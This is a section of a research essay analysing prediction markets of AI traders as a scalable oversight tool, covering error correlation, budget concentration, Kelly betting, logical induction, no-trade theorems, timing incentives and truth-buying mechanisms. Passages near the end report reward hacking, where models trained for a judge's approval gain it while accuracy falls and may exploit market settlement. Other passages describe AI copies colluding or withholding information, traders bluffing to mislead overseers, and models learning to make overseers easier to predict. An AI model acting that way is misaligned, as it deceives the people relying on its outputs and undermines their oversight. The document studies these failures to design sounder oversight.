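Evidence on whether bigger human markets are better is mixed. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* (Brown and Yang, 2018) uses a natural experiment in tennis betting. The Queen's Club tournament takes place every June, and in even-numbered years it competes for gamblers' attention with a football World Cup or European Championship. In those years, trades on tennis matches were 18% less frequent before play and 15% less frequent during it. The average gap between the price and the result was 13% larger before play and 16% larger during it.

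The sample has 13 million prices but only six tournaments, three of each kind, so one unusual year could strongly affect the results. Brown and Yang also can't tell why the larger crowds did better. More bettors may have brought more information, or careless bettors may have brought money that made research worthwhile for others. In an LMSR, the operator's subsidy can provide that money. Only the first explanation would be a reason to add AI traders, and only if the new traders have information the others lack.

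Markets can also work with few people. Atanasov and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Healy and co-authors as evidence that a limited number of forecasters is enough. In their own experiment, the automated market maker lowered the Brier score by 14%, and its advantage was largest on questions with fewer than 100 traders. But "few" is relative, since the typical question attracted more than 70 traders.

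Which people traded mattered more than how many. In another season of the same project, a market of 122 people with excellent records was more accurate (Brier score 0.173) than a market of 404 ordinary forecasters (0.215). Among forecasters who gave probabilities in teams, two elite teams with about 26 people in total were more accurate than over 300 ordinary forecasters. Using all ten elite teams instead of two improved the score only from 0.176 to 0.166.

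On the large exchanges, too, a minority of traders does the most to make prices accurate. *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* describes research by Gomez-Cram and three co-authors on 1.7 million Polymarket accounts. About 3% of the accounts made persistent profits and were responsible for most of the price movement towards the right outcome. The rest did most of the trading, and their losses funded those profits. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) puts the exact share at 3.14%, which is still about 54,000 accounts, spread over 210,322 markets.

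Profit alone doesn't reliably show which traders belong to that minority. According to The Jerusalem Post, only 12% of the biggest winners in the study did better than simulated luck would explain. An operator who judged AI traders by their first few wins would also mistake luck for skill.

*Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) analyses the closest human counterpart to a small market among models. Traders used an LMSR and had enough points to push the price to whatever they believed. Large trades made prices more informative when they came from people who kept pushing the price back towards their own earlier estimate whenever others moved it away. Large trades by everyone else made prices less informative.

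Across 152 markets, an average of three traders behaved this way, or about 7% of participants. Markets with two or more of them predicted outcomes better than markets with one or none. One explanation from economic theory is that a lone informed trader can earn more by trading on its knowledge slowly, while two have to compete to trade first. But the method detects informed traders only when prices are wrong often enough for them to keep correcting. In four other sets of LMSR markets, on whether scientific experiments would replicate, markets where the method found more of these traders had less informative prices. Two informed traders is therefore a reasonable guess at the minimum needed, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

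*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the exchange Kalshi. Its traders were not a representative sample of the public, but their make-up didn't affect prices through the direction of their trades. The study attributes this to traders who sought only profit. These traders may partly have been keeping Kalshi's prices in line with those on other exchanges, which models judging a new proof couldn't do.

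### Does anyone in the crowd know?

This suggests that the effective number can make a market look worse than it is. The formula describes an average, in which one trader who knows the answer has little weight among nine who don't. In a market, that trader can move the price most of the way to the right value alone if it has enough money, so the operator then needs a good chance that at least one trader knows the answer.

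Correlation reduces this chance too. Suppose a trader catches a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. With ten independent traders, the chance that at least one catches it is 89%. Now suppose the traders are copies of a model that can never catch two thirds of these flaws and catches the remaining third 60% of the time. Each copy still catches 20% overall, but the chance that at least one of ten copies catches a flaw is only 33%, and a thousand copies would do no better.

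In Kohli's main task, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. At least one was right on the other 949, while the majority was right on only 720. A market that always followed a correct judge when there was one would therefore get 229 more items right than the majority did. Much of that gain is probably out of reach, though. Nine judges picking at random from three labels would include a correct pick 97% of the time, and a trader that is right by luck has no more reason to bet heavily than one that is wrong.

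Open-ended questions better measure what models know, since lucky guesses are rare. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 leading models and counted how often they all failed the same question. On open-ended mathematics, programming and science questions, this happened 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. It almost never happened when the same science questions were multiple-choice. An operator who knows only the average ρ may therefore badly underestimate how often the whole crowd will miss something.

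### Is there a minimum number?

For copies of one model, the useful maximum is easier to state than the minimum. At a correlation of ρ = 0.70, five copies provide 92% of the independence that an unlimited number could. Running forty copies makes sense only if each one searches for different evidence, which would lower ρ. Different models add more independence than copies do, but at the correlations that Begin and colleagues and Kohli measured, even an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to about three independent traders at most.

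That is too few for some designs. The self-resolving market needed 45 later traders with independent clues when each clue was right 70% of the time. Copies of one model can't supply independent clues, even if they trade from many accounts.

Nobody can give a universal minimum number of traders, because ρ depends on which models are in the crowd and what they have to judge. The number also depends on how accurate each trader is. One trader with 78% accuracy did better than three independent traders with 68% accuracy each. A market in which a single informed trader can set the price needs fewer traders than one that averages everybody's opinion.

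An operator can at least measure ρ for its own traders on questions with known answers, and count how often they all fail on the same question. In Kohli's data, the effective number stabilized after about 200 questions. This estimate may be too optimistic for the questions that matter most, because questions with known answers tend to be easier. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.7 independent ones on the items that people found clearest, compared with 2.2 on the full set.

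## How evenly must the money be spread?

The effective numbers above weight every trader's answer equally, but a market doesn't. A trader can move the price only until its money runs out, so one rich trader who is wrong can outweigh several poor ones who are right.

### How far a budget reaches

In an LMSR market on a yes-or-no question, a trader who spends S dollars on "yes" when the price is p moves the price to

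1 − (1 − p) e^(−S/b)

How far a trader can move the price therefore depends on the ratio of its budget to *b*. Starting from 0.50 with *b* = 100, the $100 that Begin and colleagues gave each agent can move the price to 0.82, and $300 can move it to about 0.98. In the main markets that Bossaerts and colleagues analysed, traders had 1,000 points at *b* = 150, enough to move the price past 0.999. Budgets were much tighter in the four sets of markets on scientific replications, where traders typically moved the price only part of the way to what they believed. An observer can't tell from such a trade whether the trader mildly disagreed with the price or ran out of money.

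With three or more outcomes, a trader with a small budget can even move a price away from its own estimate. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) reports that in some such markets no scoring rule leads a budget-limited trader to move prices directly towards its belief. Suppose a judge can give verdict A, B or C, each priced at one third, and a trader estimates their chances at 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. If the trader has only $10 at *b* = 100, it expects the most profit from spending it all on A. That raises the price of A to 0.40 and lowers the other two to 0.30, so the price of B moves further from the trader's estimate of 0.35.

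Small budgets add up when traders agree. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Devanur, Dudík and colleagues, 2015) shows that in LMSR markets, two traders with the same belief and budgets B and B′ move the price exactly as far as one trader with that belief and a budget of B + B′. For example, three traders with $30 each who all put the probability at 0.80 can together push the price from 0.50 to just under 0.80, as one trader with $90 would.

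### The price as an average of beliefs

When nobody has enough money to set the price alone, its meaning depends on how much each trader chooses to bet. One well-studied rule is Kelly betting, which maximises the long-run growth rate of a trader's wealth. A trader who believes *p* when the price is π stakes this share of its wealth:

(p − π)/(1 − π) on "yes", if p is above π

(π − p)/π on "no", if p is below π

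For example, a trader who believes 0.80 at a price of 0.50 stakes 60% of what it has.

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that if everyone bets like this, the price π equals the average of the traders' beliefs *p*, weighted by wealth. Under the rule, a trader with a share *w* of all the money orders w(p − π)/(π(1 − π)) contracts, where a negative number means a bet on "no". Buyers and sellers match when these orders add up to zero, which happens only when π is the sum of every trader's *w* times its *p*.

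In the pictures example, suppose one trader has $550 and has misread the third child's count, so it puts the chance of a "wrong" ruling at 0.30. Nine others, with $50 each, have redone the addition and put the chance at 0.90. The price is 0.55 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.57. At that price the nine spend $345 on 606 contracts, and the rich trader spends $261 betting against them. If all ten traders had $100 each, the price would be 0.84.

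This theorem is about traders who bet against each other and ignore their own effect on the price. In a market with an automated market maker, the operator's opening price can also influence the final price. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues, 2014) finds that with one kind of risk-averse trader, the market ends at a weighted combination of the traders' beliefs and its starting point.

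### Manski's objection

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, argued that a price may be a poor guide to what traders believe on average. His traders have fixed budgets and care only about expected money, so each stakes their whole budget on whichever side seems underpriced, even if only slightly. If the price of "yes" is π, a dollar buys 1/π "yes" contracts or 1/(1 − π) "no" contracts, so the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts match only when the share of money on "yes" equals π. The price is therefore the share of money held by traders who give "yes" a probability higher than the price.

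With the ten traders above, the price would be 0.45, because the nine who put the probability at 0.90 hold 45% of the money. It would also be 0.45 if those nine put the probability at 0.50 or were certain, because the price depends on how the money is divided and not on how sure the traders are.

Manski's example is a contract that paid out if Saddam Hussein lost power by June 2003. It traded at 0.75 in early October 2002. On Manski's assumptions, 75% of traders thought the chance was higher than 0.75, but their average belief could have been anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.94. The average is lowest if three quarters of traders put the chance barely above 0.75 and the rest put it at zero, and highest if three quarters are certain he will lose power and the rest put the chance just under 0.75. In general, if the price is π, the average lies between π² and 2π − π².

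Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, argue that Manski's assumptions are the worst case, not the best case he suggested they might be, because most people don't stake everything on a small advantage. They show that when traders bet by the Kelly rule, the price exactly equals the average belief. Under other attitudes to risk, the price was typically within a percentage point of the average when beliefs were spread evenly over a ten-point range. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, also resolves Manski's puzzle by considering risk aversion and the distribution of beliefs.

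Wolfers and Zitzewitz also had some field evidence. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost $0.55, while polls found that 62% of people thought Bush the more likely winner. The average belief that fitted both facts was between 0.54 and 0.59 under every combination of risk attitude and belief distribution they tried. They also compared betting prices with contestants' probability forecasts for American football games. The prices were close to the average forecast but a little more extreme.

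This reply is convincing for ordinary human markets, but Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices are less reliable when they are near 0 or 1, or when beliefs are very dispersed. Beliefs could easily be dispersed in a market on a hidden flaw, where traders who found the flaw might put its probability at 0.95 and those who missed it at 0.10. Begin and colleagues' overconfident agents would also produce this kind of split whenever they disagreed.

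An operator of AI traders can avoid the dispute by asking each model for a probability and having a program place the Kelly bet. One problem is that a Kelly bettor that reports 100% stakes everything it has, so an overconfident model goes bankrupt at its first mistake. Begin and colleagues' rule is more cautious, staking half as much as Kelly at a price of 0.50. The other problem is that the operator could calculate a wealth-weighted average of the models' probabilities without running a market. In that case, the useful part of the market is how it changes the weights as questions resolve.

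### The effective number with unequal shares

The formula for the effective number of traders extends easily to unequal budgets if each trader's errors count in proportion to its share of the money. Let C be the capital concentration, the sum of the squared shares. With error rate *e* and error correlation ρ as before, the variance of the weighted average is

e(1 − e) × (C + (1 − C)ρ)

because the squared shares add up to C and the products of different traders' shares add up to 1 − C. The effective number is therefore

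M = 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)C)

With N equal shares, C is 1/N and this becomes the earlier formula. Survey statisticians use the same correction when respondents have unequal weights and correlated answers. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999) derive a more general form in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*.

For one trader with 55% of the money and nine with 5% each, C = 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325. Ten traders then count as:

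| ρ | Equal shares | One with 55%, nine with 5% | One with 91%, nine with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Unequal budgets do the most damage when the traders are independent. Copies of one Llama model have a correlation of 0.70, so they are hardly independent at all. An operator whose traders are all copies of one model would gain very little by equalising their budgets.

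These numbers come from a calculation that assumes the price is a wealth-weighted average and all traders are equally accurate. Nobody has measured the numbers in a market. Begin and colleagues leave experiments with different starting wealth to future work.

The assumption of equal accuracy matters most. Suppose instead that the ten traders make independent errors that average out to zero, and that the rich trader's average squared error is one eleventh of each other trader's. Then the best possible shares are 55% for the rich trader and 5% for each of the others, and the market is as accurate as one with twenty ordinary traders holding equal shares. If all ten had equal money, it would be only as accurate as one with eleven.

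### When concentration is learning

Markets can reach a good division of money by themselves if traders keep their winnings. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that, with Kelly bettors, a trader's share of the money is multiplied by p/π if the answer is yes and by (1 − p)/(1 − π) if it is no, where p is the trader's probability of yes and π is the market price. This is Bayes' rule, with each trader's share as the prior probability that it is the one to believe.

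Take ten traders with equal money and a series of answers that the judge rules wrong. One trader checks the working and says 0.90 every time, while the other nine say 0.30:

| Rulings so far | Careful trader's share | Next price | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The price has become much better over these four rulings because the careful trader now has most of the money. The same shift in money would have cut the effective number of traders from 10 to 1.2 if they were independent and equally accurate.

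Beygelzimer and colleagues also show that, over any series of questions, the market's total log loss (the negative of its logarithmic score) exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where *w* is that trader's starting share. This is because the excess at any point equals the logarithm of the factor by which the trader's share has grown, and no share can exceed 100%. In the example, the market's total loss over four questions is 2.62 and the careful trader's is 0.42. The excess is 2.20, and it can never pass ln 10, or about 2.30.

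This suggests that if the market will settle many questions, starting shares needn't be very even. The limit is 2.30 for a trader that starts with 10% of the money and 4.61 for one that starts with 1%. Over 1,000 rulings, that is about 0.002 and 0.005 per ruling. But if the judge rules on only 2% of questions, 1,000 questions produce 20 rulings, and the limits rise to 0.12 and 0.23 per ruling. An operator that expects few rulings therefore has more reason to start with even shares, unless it already knows which models are better.

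The guarantee is only relative to the best trader, so it helps little if every trader misses the same flaws. The market also rewards traders for predicting the judge. If the judge regularly overlooks a certain kind of error, traders that expect this gain money, and the price becomes better at predicting the judge's mistaken verdicts.

Past success may not carry over to new subjects either. In Bossaerts and colleagues' markets, which ranged from geopolitics to epidemics, one person traded like an informed trader in 64 markets but not in 42 others. A model that got rich on arithmetic might know little about computer security, yet its money would still have the most influence on prices there. An operator could keep a separate budget for each subject, though each budget would then be based on fewer rulings.

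Smaller bets would also slow the concentration. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders who bet repeatedly on an event with a 50% chance. With full Kelly bets, the price followed the event's observed frequency very closely, even though each trader's beliefs stayed fixed. When the traders staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth was more evenly spread after 150 rounds, but the price kept fluctuating because recent results had too much influence.

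One model may eventually hold nearly all the money, and the market will then make the same mistakes as that model. Its rivals can win money back only when it is wrong on questions that a judge settles. A model can also reach this position by luck, since early wins give it more to bet with on later questions. Abernethy and colleagues are more optimistic about budget-limited markets and find that well-informed traders gain influence while malicious ones have limited impact. Their result doesn't cover a trader who can also influence the judge's verdict.

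### Whose money is it?

The AI traders in the experiments so far own nothing. Begin and colleagues' $100 budgets are just numbers in a program. In a working market, the money would come from the operator, the model's developer or an outside investor. Whoever provided it would decide which model trades, how much it can risk and whether to refill its account after losses. Refills weaken the learning described above, because a bad trader with a rich backer can keep its influence over the price.

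Counting accounts can therefore greatly overstate the number of independent traders. Suppose the owner of the 55% trader replaces it with five identical copies that hold 11% each. Together they have the same effect on the price, because budgets add up when beliefs are equal. But an operator who calculates concentration from all fourteen accounts and assumes their errors are independent will get 12 independent traders, when the true number is 3.1. Even if the copies answer separately and their errors have a correlation of 0.70, the true number is 4.0.

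To avoid this, the operator must know which model runs each account and who funds the account. One owner with two different models may get more varied answers, but can still instruct both to push the price in the same direction.

### Every possible trader

In theory, a market could include every trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, design such a market to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A contract pays $1 if a statement is true. A slow process that publishes more theorems every day takes the place of a judge.

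Each trader is a program that reads past prices and places orders. It must be efficiently computable, meaning its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of days. A trader "exploits" the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The market's prices form a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market.

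Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a market exists by describing one:

1. An algorithm lists all the efficiently computable traders, and trader number *k* joins on day *k*.
2. Each trader gets finite budgets, and the algorithm scales down or cancels any trade that could lose more than a budget allows.
3. The algorithm combines all the traders into one, giving trader *k* a weight of 1/2^k.
4. On day *n*, it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2^n, whichever statements turn out to be true.

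The daily limits add up to less than $1, so the combined trader can never exploit the market, which means none of its members can either. Suitable prices always exist because traders must adjust their orders gradually as prices change. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, a contract on the statement "this contract costs less than 50 cents" could have no stable price, since they would buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more.

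The money in this market is spread very unevenly. The first trader has half of it, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Some inequality is unavoidable, since infinitely many traders can't have equal shares of a finite sum. With these shares, the capital concentration is one third, so by the earlier formula infinitely many independent, equally accurate traders would count as only three.

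The market still offers strong guarantees. Every price eventually settles, because otherwise a trader could make unlimited money by repeatedly buying low and selling high. The settled prices are also logically consistent, so a statement can't have a higher settled price than one it implies. Long before they settle, prices come to reflect patterns that haven't yet been proved. For example, if the distant digits of π are hard to predict, the market comes to price each claim that a particular one is a 7 at about 10%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists ten such properties, which all follow from the two requirements that a computer can calculate the prices and that no efficient trader can exploit them.

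An operator can't use any of this to work out how long to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computer program can take any provable statement and any margin, such as 0.01, and give a day after which the price will stay within that margin of 1. If such a program existed, a computer could use it to find out whether any statement has a proof. It would search for a proof while checking whether the price is ever outside a margin after the day given for that margin. If the statement is provable, the search succeeds. If it isn't, the price settles below 1, so the computer eventually finds a price outside a margin. But mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general procedure can decide whether a statement has a proof.

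Even the Kelly limit, which gives a number, would be of little use with these starting shares. If a Kelly bettor starts with 1/2^k of the money, the limit on the market's excess loss is 0.69*k*. The traders are in an arbitrary order, so *k* could be a billion or far more for a useful trader. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". By contrast, the limit for ten models with equal budgets is 2.30.

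## What must traders be paid for?

A budget lets a trader move the price, but the trader also needs a reason to trade. If traders only bet against each other, a sensible trader may never have one, because anyone willing to take the other side of a bet probably knows something the trader doesn't.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved a formal version of this worry in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. Suppose traders dislike risk, agree on how to interpret evidence, and have already made every trade worth making for other reasons, such as insurance. If they then receive private information, they won't trade with each other, whatever the rules of the market. The theorem assumes that their willingness to trade is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

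Their example is an even bet of one dollar. Call the traders Alice, who wins if the answer is yes, and Bob, who wins if it is no. There are five possible situations:

| Situation | Probability, with "yes" | Probability, with "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Alice can only distinguish the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}, while Bob can only distinguish {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. In situation 3, Alice gives "yes" a two-thirds chance and Bob gives "no" a two-thirds chance, so both seem to have a good bet. But each can learn from the other's acceptance:

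- Bob refuses in situation 1, where "yes" is 80% likely.
- If Alice sees {1, 2} and Bob accepts, the situation must be 2, where "no" is 75% likely. So Alice refuses whenever she sees {1, 2}.
- If Bob sees {2, 3} and Alice accepts, the situation must therefore be 3, where the chances are even.

Alice can reason the same way from situation 5 and conclude that Bob accepts only in situation 3. The bet that looked good to both of them is a coin flip, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will decline it. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's refusal to join any club that would have him as a member.

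Milgrom and Stokey conclude that private information is worth nothing to its owner in such a market. If so, no trader would spend anything on checking an answer. The theorem also assumes that traders interpret evidence the same way, which fits copies of one model better than it fits people. The copies may not all reason carefully enough to refuse bad bets, but the careless ones lose their money.

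Real exchanges avoid the problem because some people trade for fun or out of overconfidence, and their losses pay the informed traders. An operator could add weak models to take these losses, but would have to keep refilling their accounts, which amounts to a subsidy.

An LMSR pays the subsidy directly. As Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, point out, even a lone trader then has a reason to reveal what it knows. If the trader believes the probability is r′ and moves the price there from r, its expected profit is

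b [r′ ln(r′/r) + (1 − r′) ln((1 − r′)/(1 − r))]

which is positive whenever r′ differs from r. The subsidy pays for changing the price and not for work. A trader that spends an hour on an answer and finds the price already right earns nothing, so its profits on other questions have to cover that hour.

### Rushing, waiting and bluffing

The subsidy gives traders a reason to trade, but not necessarily to trade straight away. Suppose Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again, and the market closes. Bob does best to trade honestly because he has only one turn, and Alice does best to trade honestly on her last turn. If she can work out Bob's clue from his trade, the closing price reflects what both of them know. Their combined expected profit is then the same whatever Alice does on her first turn, so she earns the most by leaving Bob as little of that profit as possible.

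How she can do that depends on how their clues relate. Here are two cases, both with *b* = 100 and contracts that pay according to the truth:

- Alice and Bob have checked the same answer, which is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each check independently gives the correct result 70% of the time.
- A proof is correct only if both halves are sound, and each half independently has a 50% chance of being sound. Alice knows whether the first half is sound, and Bob knows about the second.

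| What they checked | Alice's first turn | Alice's expected profit | Bob's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer | Trades honestly | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| The same answer | Waits | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| Half a proof each | Trades honestly | 21.6 | 34.7 |
| Half a proof each | Waits | 34.7 | 21.6 |

Alice should hurry when they have checked the same answer, and wait when they have checked different halves. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) calls two clues substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. For predicting rain, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together.

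Chen and Waggoner prove that if traders' clues are substitutes in a strong sense, which also covers partial and garbled versions of each clue, then traders reveal what they know as soon as they can in every equilibrium (a set of strategies where nobody can gain by changing theirs alone). If the clues are complements in the same strong sense, traders wait as long as they can in every equilibrium. According to *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022), under the logarithmic rule, clues are substitutes if they are independent once you know the answer, like the two checks above, and complements if they are independent when you don't know it, like the two halves of the proof.

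Alice can also bluff, which is worse than waiting. Suppose she has found a flaw in her half, so she knows the proof is wrong. The price opens at 0.25, and she could earn 28.8 by pushing it almost to 0 immediately. Instead, she could buy until the price reaches 0.50, as she would if her half were sound. If Bob believes her and his own half is sound, he will push the price towards 1. Alice can then make a huge profit by pushing it back down.

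Bob should expect this, so he won't trust her completely. Chen and colleagues work out an equilibrium for a simplified version, in which Alice can only be honest or pretend that her half is sound. Their version has two coins instead of two halves of a proof, and the bet is that both land heads. With the odds above, when Alice has found a flaw, she bluffs a third of the time, and Bob raises the price only to 0.75 when his half is sound. The bluff costs Alice 40.5 on her first trade. But Bob's half is sound with probability 0.5, and she then earns 138.6 by pushing the price from 0.75 almost to 0. On average she makes 28.8, the same as she would have earned by being honest.

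The closing price is right whether or not she bluffs. But for a while the market may put a 75% chance on a worthless proof, and an operator who reads the price too early could approve the proof.

The problem is worse in a market with no last trade. Chen and colleagues prove that if clues are independent outright, such a market has no equilibrium in which traders reveal everything within a finite number of trades. They propose a discounted LMSR, in which later trades earn less. For example, if each trade pays 25% less than the one before, waiting earns Alice 19.5 instead of 34.7, so she would rather trade honestly first. Bluffing may still pay, but they prove that the price approaches its full-information value exponentially. However, a trader who finds an error late earns less for correcting it, although the error matters just as much.

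A simpler remedy is to let each trader trade only once, so that no one has a later trade to set up. The operator should also set the order of trades. Chen and colleagues show that traders with independent clues prefer to let others go first if they can choose when to trade.

Changing the payment formula is a less promising remedy. Chen and Waggoner found that, in general, an operator cannot always find a scoring rule that makes a given set of clues substitutes. Many real clues also fall between substitutes and complements. According to *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020), finding the equilibrium for such clues may require new techniques even if Alice and Bob get just two turns each.

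Copies of one model checking the same answer are an extreme case of substitutes. In the pictures example, whichever copy trades first expects to make 19, and the others make nothing because the price is already where they would move it. If ten copies trade in random order, each expects only 1.9, so a subsidy that covers the cost of one check won't cover ten. By contrast, specialists who each check part of a long proof can earn plenty, but they have a reason to wait.

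### Paying for a change of mind

A buyer could also pay for evidence instead of bets. Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar* describes a way to get the answer to a yes-or-no question from an expert the buyer doesn't trust. The buyer can verify each piece of evidence but can't tell what the expert has left out. Grace suggests paying the expert every time the buyer's mind changes within a set period. If the buyer were about to end up with the wrong answer, the expert could earn one more payment by showing the rest of the evidence.

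The buyer might cheat by privately accepting the evidence but refusing to admit that they changed their mind. To prevent this, Grace would have the buyer commit to acting or betting on their stated belief when the period ends.

Suppose the buyer leans slightly towards "no", and the expert knows six facts that favour "yes" and five that favour "no", all equally weighty. Showing all the facts together changes the buyer's mind once. Showing them one at a time, alternating between the two sides and starting with a "yes" fact, changes it eleven times, and the buyer still ends up at "yes", which is right. But if there is only time for ten messages, the expert does best by changing the buyer's mind ten times, which leaves the buyer at "no".

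Paul Christiano gave up on the scheme for a related reason: the liar has an incentive to split its information into ever smaller pieces. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger responds by proposing a myopic model, as he would for his own arguer. He doesn't consider this an extra burden because he thinks almost every oversight scheme needs some kind of myopia. Without it, for example, a model trained to imitate a human who consults it might learn to make that human easier to predict.

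An LMSR removes the incentive to split without requiring myopia, at least for a trader acting alone. Moving the price from 0.50 to 0.80 in ten steps earns the same as moving it in one, and moving it up and back down earns nothing. The blog post *Discussion Contests* combines the two ideas. It proposes paying speakers for how much information they add, measured by changes in a market price. Speakers could bid for each short period on stage. Unlike Grace's buyer, the traders who set that price would lose money if a speaker misled them.

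### Paying for what survives correction

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh keep the buyer but change what the buyer pays for. In the earlier example, a seller knows one fact that raises a buyer's estimate from 10% to 40% and a second fact that then lowers it to 20%. The 40% is a fair average over what the buyer doesn't know, because the missing context has a two-thirds chance of raising the estimate to 50% and a one-third chance of lowering it to 20%.

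The table shows how much the facts improve the buyer's expected score under the logarithmic rule, multiplied by 100 to match *b* = 100:

| What the seller reveals | Value to a buyer who knows only this | Value to a buyer who knows both facts |
|---|---|---|
| The first fact alone | 31.1 | −4.7 |
| Both facts | 4.4 | 4.4 |

(The paper compares scores only for the case in which the event happens, which makes the first fact alone look twice as valuable as both. Averaged over both outcomes, it looks seven times as valuable.)

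With the context, the buyer would see that the first fact alone made their forecast worse.

Their solution, the marginal value mechanism, is a way to reward models in training:

1. One copy of the model gives a human evaluator some information to help with a decision.
2. More copies, which all know the same things, take turns adding information.
3. After each contribution, someone records the decision the evaluator would make with the information so far.
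4. The process stops when the next copy expects to gain nothing by adding more.
5. The evaluator looks back with all the information and estimates how much each contribution improved the decision.

If dₙ is the decision after contribution *n* and U is how good a decision is, the reward for that contribution is

Rₙ = E[U(dₙ) − U(dₙ₋₁) | everything contributed] − cost of contribution n

Suppose the first copy reveals only the first fact. The next copy can earn 9.2 by adding the second, which leaves the first copy with −4.7. The first copy does better by revealing both facts, which earns it 4.4. A copy gains nothing by splitting a message into pieces, because the rewards for the pieces add up to the reward for the whole. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh present the mechanism as a generalisation of Hubinger's market making to tasks beyond yes-or-no forecasts.

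Their main theorem shows that, in equilibrium, the first copy gives a message that no later copy can profitably add to, either because nothing useful remains or because another copy would undercut the addition. All the later copies therefore stay silent. Of all such messages, the first copy chooses the one that looks most valuable on its own.

So the theorem guarantees a message that survives correction, which isn't always the most helpful one. It also requires that nobody knows in advance which copy will be the last. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh warn that with a fixed number of contributors, the copies could collude to get the largest total reward. In the example, two copies that shared their rewards would reveal only the first fact, because they would then receive 31.1 between them instead of 4.4. This plan fails if a third copy might arrive and earn 9.2 by adding the second fact.

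Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also give a counterexample to their own mechanism. An evaluator has to choose between options 0 and 1, and the right choice is worth 1 point. At first, option 0 looks better. The model has three relevant pieces of information:

- The first shows that option 1 is better, and costs almost nothing to provide.
- The second seems to refute the first, and is also cheap.
- The third refutes the second, but costs 100 points.

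Given everything the model knows, option 1 is better. But if one copy provides the first piece of information, another can profit by adding the second, and no copy will then spend 100 points to earn 1 by adding the third. The first copy foresees this and says nothing, so the evaluator chooses option 0. A correct proof could be withheld for the same reason if someone can raise a plausible objection in a paragraph but answering it takes a hundred pages.

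Usually nobody would have to write the expensive reply. If a copy could profit from writing it, the cheap refutation would earn nothing, and the first piece would be enough. An operator could therefore try raising the reward for a better decision to more than 100 points without changing the costs. But this would also encourage models to write a hundred pages for tiny improvements.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss can't exceed the cost of defending the truth. Even if they succeed, the guarantee would be useless here, because it would only limit the loss to 100 points on a decision worth 1. It would be more useful for decisions with much higher stakes.

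They propose a different scheme for sellers who already have the information. A buyer sends a language model to read the offers and choose which to buy. That model can itself buy information about the offers, and so on down to a fixed depth. Everything it buys must also reach the final decision. Their example is a choice between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. The first round of offers includes the facts that legumes are toxic and rice is unhealthy, and the next includes the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the fact about boiling is used only to choose between the first two facts, the buyer eats rice, even though boiled legumes would be better.

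Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh built a working server for this second scheme, but they report no experiments on how language models behave under either scheme.

### Training reward or play money

These theories assume that traders want to be paid, but a language model has no obvious use for money. Its payment can be a reward that changes the model during training, or play money mentioned in its prompt.

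A training reward works even if the model doesn't want anything, because training makes whatever behavior earned a high reward more common. Models clearly respond to such rewards. In the experiments by Wang and by Kenton and colleagues, models trained for a judge's approval got more of it even as their accuracy fell. A model trained on trading profits would probably learn to make profits too, including by exploiting weaknesses in how the market settles its bets.

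A subsidy given as training reward costs the operator no cash, so the real expenses are computing and the judge's time. The traders still need the subsidy, though. If models trained by betting only against each other, those with weak information would lose to better-informed ones, and training would gradually teach them to stop trading. A logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) would instead reward them for every trade that improves the price on average.

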